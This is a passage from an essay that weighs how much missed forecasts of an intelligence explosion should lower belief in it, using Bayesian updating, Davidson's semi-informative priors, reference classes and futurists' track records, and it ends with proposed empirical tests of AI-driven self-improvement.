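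Luu also objects that Kurzweil kept using the method that had produced the missed dates. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In 2016 he expected this by 2029, so the expected wait had grown from ten years to thirteen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that long-range forecasters improve so little partly because their questions take many years to resolve, which leaves them few chances to check their predictions and learn from them.

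Postponing or redefining a prediction also makes it hard to refute. Good moved his date from 1978 to about 1994, and Kurzweil has kept 2045 but changed what he says will happen then. A wide probability distribution can be similarly hard to refute. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Its arrival or absence in any single year of that range could not show that she was wrong.

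Formulas add to the problem by making guesses look like measurements. Bellina and colleagues, for example, gave their date for infinite world output an error margin of less than five months.

These are good reasons to distrust the dates. They don't yet show how far anyone should lower their belief in an explosion.

### Twenty-seven quiet years

Bayes' rule determines how much missed dates should change any starting belief in the argument. It compares how likely the evidence was if a claim is true with how likely it was if the claim is false.

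Someone who, at the end of 1999, gave a 50% chance to an explosion between 2000 and 2099, and thought every year equally likely, would lower that chance to 42% if 2026 ended without one. The original estimate can be represented as 200 equally likely futures, 100 with no explosion in that period and 100 with one, each in a different year. Reaching the end of 2026 without an explosion rules out 27 of these futures. Of the 173 that remain, 73 contain an explosion, which is 42%.

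Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities:

new belief = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.73/1.73 = 42%

The 0.73 is the chance of 27 years without an explosion if one is coming this century, and the 1 is the chance if none is coming. Belief falls by only eight points because 27 years without an explosion were likely either way.

Someone else might have started at 50% but put 95% of that belief on the years before 2027. For that person, if an explosion was coming, 27 years without one had only a 5% chance, so belief falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. The same evidence hardly changes the other person's belief.

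| Share of the belief placed before 2027 | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (evenly spread) | 8% | 42% | 87% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, posed the same problem about a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. Similarly, for the person with the evenly spread belief, an explosion this century now looks less likely than it did in 1999, but the chance of one in the coming year has risen from 0.5% to 0.58%.

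None of the 61 students who tried these problems, or a version about a late bus, got the right numbers. Two-thirds of the answers kept fixed a probability that should have changed. Applied to AI, one version of this mistake leaves belief at 50% no matter how many years pass. Another lowers it by half a percentage point for every uneventful year, to 36.5%, which is too low.

The calculation also covers only an explosion this century, but the mechanism could be sound even if nobody builds a good enough machine until 2150. Suppose the mechanism is sound in half of the futures without an explosion this century. Belief in the mechanism then starts at 75% and falls to 71% if the dates were evenly spread, or to 52% if 95% of them lay before 2027. A believer who had allowed for a late start can therefore keep much of their belief in the mechanism even if their timetable was badly wrong.

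### Ten misses can be one observation

If ten people predicted an explosion before 2000, they were all wrong for the same reason, which is that none happened by then. Someone who already knows this learns nothing more about the explosion from hearing the ten predictions.

Counting each missed date separately would be a large error. In the example with evenly spread belief, the quiet years multiply the odds of an explosion by 0.73, which gives a probability of 42%. Applying that factor ten times, once for each forecaster whose date passed, would give 4%. When the dates differ, a later miss adds only the evidence from the years since the previous one.

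The forecasters were not independent of each other either. Muehlhauser found in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that most of the collected forecasts came from three groups of people.

Missed dates add up as evidence against a method if each date was an independent test of it. Suppose a sound method gets 80% of its dates right and an unsound one gets 10%. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should think the method only 18% likely to be sound after one miss, and 5% after two.

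Distrusting a method only means ignoring its results. If a stopped clock reads noon, that is no evidence that it isn't noon. Yudkowsky (2021) makes this point about Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with the slogan "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence". A broken argument for human-level AI in 2010 did not make that outcome any less likely than if nobody had offered the argument.

Yudkowsky also cites a joke, attributed to Charles Platt, that every AI forecast puts AI thirty years away. If forecasters would say "thirty years" whatever the truth was, neither their forecasts nor the failure of those forecasts is evidence about whether AI is coming.

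### Good's "if"

The best reply to the record of missed dates is that Good's argument is conditional. Good argued that an intelligence explosion will follow if somebody builds a machine that designs machines better than people can. Only building such a machine and seeing no explosion could refute this, and nobody had built one by 1978, 1994 or 2000.

This reply is logically correct, but a claim that nobody has been able to test hasn't passed any tests either. Defenders can't dismiss sixty years without an intelligence explosion as irrelevant and also count the argument's survival over those years in its favour.

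The reply also protects less of Good's thinking than it seems to. He believed that going from a machine with a baby's intelligence to one with Newton's would add little to the cost, and that the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many. The past few years of AI development are direct evidence about those beliefs. Useful systems have arrived gradually, and for a long time they were better than people at some things and much worse at others. That counts against a sudden start, though not against acceleration later.

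Whether the argument's condition has been met no longer has a simple yes or no answer, because AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026. If the mechanism works in degrees, progress should already be somewhat faster than it would have been without AI, and METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic suggests that it is. If AI's share of the work keeps rising but the pace of progress doesn't, the reply that the argument is only conditional will get weaker every year. A defender who then kept raising the level of automation required would make the argument unfalsifiable.

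### Seen from before the event

Another reply is that technologies often arrive even after people have wrongly predicted when they would. Yudkowsky's examples are aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. People foresaw both, but some expected them decades too early, and others said two years beforehand that they were fifty years away.

The examples show that something can arrive after a run of missed dates, but not that it usually does, because they were chosen from things that did arrive. Forecasters have also missed a run of dates for life expectancy to start rising by more than a year every year, which still hasn't happened. Estimating the probability of success after missed dates would require a list of predicted technologies compiled without regard to how the predictions turned out.

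A stronger reply is that until human-level AI arrives, every expired forecast of it must have failed. A 100% failure rate is therefore equally likely whether human-level AI is near or impossible, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the probability of either. The time that has passed does count, but the calculation of 42% already includes it.

The comparison of old forecasts with new ones has a similar flaw. Armstrong and Sotala reported that predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, which suggests that current ones will fail too. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that Armstrong and Sotala compared failed predictions with all predictions, not old ones with new ones. The full set included the failed predictions, so some of the resemblance came from this overlap.

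A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* uses a selection effect to argue that AI is near. More people wonder when AI will arrive as it gets closer, so a randomly chosen one of them probably lives close to its arrival. If their number doubled every five years until AI arrived, half of them would live in the last five years. This argument assumes that interest keeps growing until AI arrives. But by Muehlhauser's account, interest in AI also surged between 1956 and 1973, and anyone who had used the argument then would have been wrong by half a century. A surge of interest could precede either the arrival of AI or another disappointment.

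### A mechanism that did fail

The conditional reply does not apply to the 1960 population model, because the model's condition was always met. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that the growth rate rises with the number of people, and the population grew every year. But the growth rate fell after 1968, so the mechanism had failed long before the predicted date of 13 November 2026, and the uneventful passing of that day added no evidence.

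Thorstad uses this history to warn against projecting accelerating growth. The warning is fair for arguments that predict an AI explosion by extending a curve. The history also shows that a feedback loop can fit the data for a long time and then break when an assumed link fails, as happened when better living conditions stopped leading to more children.

How far the failure of the population forecast carries over to AI depends on whether the feedback loop in AI research has a step that could weaken in a similar way. Greater wealth doesn't lead to fewer copies of software the way it led to fewer births. But the companies that run the software might decide to stop, or governments might make them. Chalmers would count that as a defeater, but it would end the growth a forecaster had predicted just as surely as falling birth rates did.

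### Starting from base rates

These calculations need a starting belief, and 50% was only an example. One way to avoid inventing a number is to ask how often similar things happen.

Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance is equally likely. The probability is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record. By the same rule, if something has failed to happen N times, its chance of happening on the next try is 1/(N + 2). If AI research began in 1956 and each of the 70 years since counts as one failed try, the chance of human-level AI in 2027 is 1 in 72.

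Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows why this rule is unsuitable. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The result also depends on how long each try lasts. If each month counts as a try, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is

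1/(N + n/v)

where v measures how firmly one holds the starting estimate. Davidson prefers a v of 1 or a little less, and considers values of N from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as the central one. The table applies the formula to the 70 years up to the end of 2026, with v = 1.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Reduction due to 70 failed years | Chance in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 97% | 12% |
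| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 58% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 41% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 19% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 7% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly change the forecast of someone who expected success at once, but barely change that of someone who always expected the work to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence that AI is still far off. Anyone who thinks AI is very unlikely in the next decade because of this failure must have started out thinking it very unlikely, before the research began.

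Calendar years may also be the wrong measure of how much has been tried. Few people worked on AI in the 1960s, and their computers were far weaker than a modern phone, so a failed year then was a smaller attempt than one now. When Davidson counted growth in research effort or computing instead, his estimate of the chance of AI by 2036 was two to four times as high. His overall estimate was 8%, and other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%.

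A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method "useless" because there is no clear-cut first try at building general AI. Davidson's answer is that the tries are only a way to spread probability over how much work the project will take, and that one could choose the spread directly. But the method leaves out how good AI has become. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities for general AI too high, since AI systems then were nowhere near human level. Now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, the same omission is more likely to make them too low.

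### Which past cases to compare

The starting chance has to come from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) identifies the choice of reference classes and the method of counting tries as the most important parts of Davidson's framework.

One of Davidson's classes is technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tries to correct for the bias in a list of successes. He derives a first-year chance of 1 in 300 on cautious assumptions and 1 in 50 on optimistic ones. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1 in 130. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though this class resembles AI the least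 despite having the best data.

These classes all concern whether human-level AI will arrive, not whether an explosion would follow. The natural comparison for an explosion is with other processes that fed their own growth, and the ones that Thorstad and others discuss eventually levelled off. This is strong evidence against growth that accelerates through many orders of magnitude, but little evidence against a few years of very fast progress, since many of those processes had such a period before they slowed down.

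Yudkowsky doubts that base rates help when the cases are too different. He mainly criticizes attempts to predict when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains, a method that goes back to Moravec. One later forecaster added up the computation in all the brains in evolutionary history and got about 10⁴³ operations. Cotra's report estimated how much computation it would take to train a network roughly the size of a brain.

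Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. He compares predicting the date from the brain's computation to predicting it from the brain's power use, about 20 watts. He argues that neither works, because an AI would use both computation and electricity very differently from a brain. Cotra's median was thirty years away, the same interval as in Platt's joke, and Yudkowsky suspects that adjustable numbers in the model helped produce that result.

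But he thinks past failures justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism", and that a new argument should be considered on its merits. He had missed a date himself, having written in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for self-improving AI to take off. He objects to people who fail at something and conclude that nobody else could do better.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviewed Cotra's report six years later and found that most of its premises had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computing, as Cotra expected, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make computing about 30% more effective each year, and the later estimate was 200%. Mostly because of this, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly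 what the model required, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. With the newer figures, a later version of the model puts human-level AI in 2030.

In Alexander's judgement, one bad estimate was enough to make Cotra's date about twenty years too late. Someone who believed, from the old record, that AI forecasts are always too early would have moved the date even later. The case also answers part of the charge of unfalsifiability. Although nobody could check Cotra's date for decades, people checked the growth rates behind it within five years and found the mistake.

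### Can anyone predict this far ahead?

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, addresses the broader worry that all long-range prediction is hopeless. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction, then extracted and graded the predictions. Karnofsky looked at the predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

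About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were right, and about 35% of Heinlein's. These figures mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky found Asimov's successes impressive, but several of Heinlein's were nearly empty, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it.

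Luu thinks futurists' record is much worse than this. He and Karnofsky disagree about Kurzweil in particular, whom Karnofsky rates between "mediocre" and "fine". They use different lists of predictions and different standards for counting one as correct. Luu's sample is better for judging professional futurists because it comes from an existing list. But he admits that he drew the more accurate forecasters he contrasts them with from memory, so his conclusions about what good forecasters do differently are less secure.

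Karnofsky claims only that the record is good enough for people to take careful forecasts about AI seriously, which is reasonable. Even if he is right, a hit rate of one-half for other people's predictions about other subjects doesn't give the singularity hypothesis a 50% chance. Luu's warning about forecasters who apply one big idea to everything is also reasonable, and it fits much of the older writing about the singularity.

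### What would count against the mechanism

The clearest test would come after AI research is fully automated. At a company where AI systems do all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software efficiency might take longer than the one before. That would mean returns to research effort are below 1, and better software alone could not keep progress accelerating. The weak version could still be true, because the company might have had a burst of rapid progress when millions of AI researchers first started work.

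Some evidence could come earlier. If research labour, including AI labour, grew tenfold and software improved no faster, it would seem that adding researchers doesn't speed up progress. The randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose could show this sooner. Chalmers's version would also look doubtful if each generation of AI brought a smaller gain in the ability to design the next one.

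Such observations could change belief far more than a missed date. Suppose someone thinks the mechanism has a 50% chance of working. If it works, they see a 10% chance that progress will slow down for several doublings after full automation. If it doesn't, they put that chance at 80%. Seeing the slowdown would lower their belief in the mechanism from 50% to 11%. In the evenly spread example, 27 years without an explosion lowered belief in an explosion this century from 50% to 42%.

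The test works only if people agree beforehand on what full automation means and which exceptions they will accept. A chip shortage or a legal ban might really explain a slowdown. But defenders who name such exceptions only after progress has slowed would be like forecasters who move a date after it has passed.
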